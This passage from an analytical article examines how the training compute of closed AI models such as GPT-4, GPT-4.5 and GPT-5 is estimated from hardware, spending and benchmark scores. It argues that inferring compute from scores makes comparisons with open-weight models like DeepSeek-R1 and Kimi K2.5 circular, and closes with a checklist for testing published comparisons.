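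The tenfold gap between R1 and o1 is therefore largely a gap between DeepSeek and developers such as Meta. It suggests that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the compute that Meta needed for a model at GPT-4o's level, but it is little evidence of how efficient OpenAI was. If OpenAI was twice as efficient as Meta, GPT-4o took about 1.9e25 FLOP and the gap is about fivefold. Seven months after GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher with only 3.3e24 FLOP, so OpenAI could conceivably have been more than twice as efficient as Meta.

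Given the average cross-validation error, the gap could be between about 4 and 21 times. At the upper end of the error interval, it could be between 2 and 48 times. Neither range accounts for the possibility that OpenAI used a different base model or much more compute for reasoning training.

Epoch AI's 2026 table leaves the training compute of both GPT-4o and o1 blank. It gives 3.5e24 FLOP for the original R1 and 4.0e24 for the version from May 2025. R1's compute lag does not depend on o1, because direct matching pairs the original R1 with GPT-4, whose compute was estimated from hardware. The resulting lag is at least 22 months.

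### Evidence that does not use scores

Epoch AI based its estimate of GPT-4's training compute on hardware. *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. At a third of their peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second each, these would take about 93 days to perform the estimated 2.1e25 operations. The inputs are secondhand and may be wrong, but the calculation doesn't use GPT-4's scores.

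Epoch AI has published both kinds of estimate for GPT-4.5. It first imputed 6.4e25 FLOP, but its 2026 table gives 3.8e26, six times as much. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, training on that cluster would take 19 to 47 days for the lower figure and about 110 to 280 days for the higher one. A run of a few weeks would be surprisingly short for what was then OpenAI's largest model, so the hardware evidence favours the higher figure.

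The choice of figure greatly affects comparisons with open-weight models. The imputed figure implies that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with 19 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, which it released two months earlier. The newer figure implies 115 times as much.

GPT-4.5 was probably a disappointing model for its size. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, an AI news site, that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. An analyst who inferred compute from coding scores would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

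Spending can also help to estimate compute if it refers to a single training run. Mistral reportedly spent up to €20 million on Mistral Large. At €1.90 an hour for each H100 and 30% utilisation, that would buy about 1.1e25 FLOP. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20–60 million, at $2 an hour and 35% utilisation, Anthropic would have used between 1.2e25 and 3.7e25 FLOP. The imputed 3.6e25 is just inside this range, and the 2.7e25 in Epoch AI's newer table is closer to the middle.

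A company's total spending is much less informative about a model's training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Yet GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Most of the money pays for experiments, so total spending can rise even when the final run gets smaller.

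Price and speed give clues to a model's size, since each token costs more and takes longer to produce if more parameters are active. OpenAI charged half as much for GPT-4o as for GPT-4 Turbo, which could mean that GPT-4o had half as many active parameters. But OpenAI might also have used better chips, served more users at once or accepted a lower profit. Even a correct parameter count isn't enough to calculate training compute, because the number of training tokens is still unknown.

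### The estimate for GPT-5

Kimi K2.5's estimated efficiency advantage depends on Epoch AI's figure of 6.6e25 FLOP for GPT-5, so it matters whether that figure was inferred from benchmark scores. The table that lists the figure has no column for the estimation method. Epoch AI probably did not use ordinary imputation from scores, because GPT-5 is a reasoning model and Epoch AI does not apply that method to reasoning models.

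Inferring a closed model's compute from its score would work badly, as a simple trial shows. The table below shows estimates of how much compute GPT-5 would have needed to reach its ECI score of 150. Each estimate starts from a single model and assumes that a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points.

| Reference model | Its training compute (FLOP) | Its ECI score | Compute inferred for GPT-5 (FLOP) |
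|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 126.0 | 1e28 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 129.1 | 8e27 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0e26 | 147.4 | 1e27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3e24 | 133.1 | 2e26 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8e24 | 148.2 | 9e24 |

The highest result is about a thousand times the lowest. Epoch AI's procedure uses many models and would not vary this much, but its answer would also depend on which models it included. Using Kimi K2.5 as the reference would make GPT-5's estimated compute only 1.6 times K2.5's, and K2.5's efficiency advantage would disappear by construction.

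Epoch AI bases its argument that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 mainly on the options OpenAI had at the time. Before September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later stages. With reasoning training, in Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could replace $200 million of pretraining with $20 million while still spending $2 million on later training. Scaling up the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and data than OpenAI had time for.

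This evidence supports the ranking of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training compute better than it supports any exact figure. The tenfold saving in pretraining is itself a rough estimate from benchmark results, so dividing GPT-4.5's compute by ten to get GPT-5's would mean inferring compute from scores again.

An analyst could instead guess GPT-5's active parameters from its price and speed and multiply by a token count. OpenAI has not published that count, so the analyst would probably have to borrow one from open-weight models. Suppose GPT-5 had 100 billion active parameters, a number chosen only for illustration:

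| Open-weight model that supplies the token count | Tokens | Implied compute for GPT-5 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 9.3e24 |
| Kimi K2.5, including K2 | 30.5 trillion | 1.8e25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 160 trillion | 9.6e25 |

The last token count is inferred from Epoch AI's estimate of gpt-oss-120b's training compute, 4.9e24 FLOP, and the model's 5.1 billion active parameters. It assumes pretraining took nearly all of the compute. OpenAI's own open-weight model may be the best guide to how OpenAI trains its models, but developers often train small models on far more data per parameter than large ones.

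Borrowing a token count from another model is also circular, but less so. If an analyst assumes GPT-5 was trained on as many tokens as K2.5, the estimated compute gap is the ratio of their active parameters, about three to one in this example. The estimate therefore leaves out any real difference in how much data OpenAI and Moonshot used. Analysts can still use it to detect a difference in efficiency, which they can't do with compute inferred from scores.

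### When imputation is good enough

Scores contain information about compute. Pimpale and colleagues found that among frontier models, two general measures of capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² of at least 0.91 (the line accounted for at least 91% of the variation). Most of these models predated reasoning training.

Epoch AI imputed training compute to find out which models had passed 1e25 FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act. These estimates only have to place a model on the correct side of the threshold. GPT-4o would stay above it unless its imputed figure was almost four times too high. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would fall below it if their figures were only 1.6 times too high, which is less than the average error. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

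Imputed compute is also reasonable for rough totals across an industry or a country, because errors that differ from model to model partly cancel in a sum. But an error in the curve itself carries through to the total. If closed developers are generally twice as efficient as the developers of the models with known compute, the imputed total will be about twice the true total.

Leaving out closed models with poor data also causes errors. With direct matching, it can shorten the compute lag but not lengthen it, because the open-weight model then matches a later closed model. Suppose Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with 3.1e25 FLOP. Its first closed match is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which gives a lag of about 31 months. If an analyst rejects Gemini's compute estimate because it partly depends on scores, the next match is Grok-3 and the lag falls to 17 months. Gemini's estimate is also based on hardware evidence,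 so it is better to keep it and report both lags. For estimating efficiency, however, it is better to leave out imputed figures than to use them.

### Checking a published comparison

A reader can test whether a claim about open and closed models' compute is circular by checking the following:

- **The method for each closed model.** Epoch AI keeps notes on individual estimates in its database, as well as the method field. The confidence label is not a substitute. *Compute-intensive models* labels GPT-4 "Speculative" although its figure comes from hardware, and labels GPT-4 Turbo, whose figure is imputed, "Unknown".
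- **Estimates built on other estimates.** The o1 figure depends on GPT-4o's. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 started from the likely compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may have inherited an imputed figure without being labelled as imputed.
- **Scores used to adjust a figure.** Inflection AI said that its closed model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4e24 FLOP. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0e25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much.
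- **The date of the data.** An analysis with GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP uses the old imputed figure, and its conclusions may change with the newer 3.8e26.
- **The models behind the curve.** If they are mostly open-weight, the imputed figures already assume that closed developers are about as efficient as open-weight ones.
- **The result without imputed figures.** Kimi K2.5's compute lag of at least 34 months passes this test, because Moonshot published K2's parameters and tokens and the estimate for GPT-4 comes from hardware. Its efficiency advantage over GPT-5 is harder to check until the inputs to the GPT-5 estimate are known.
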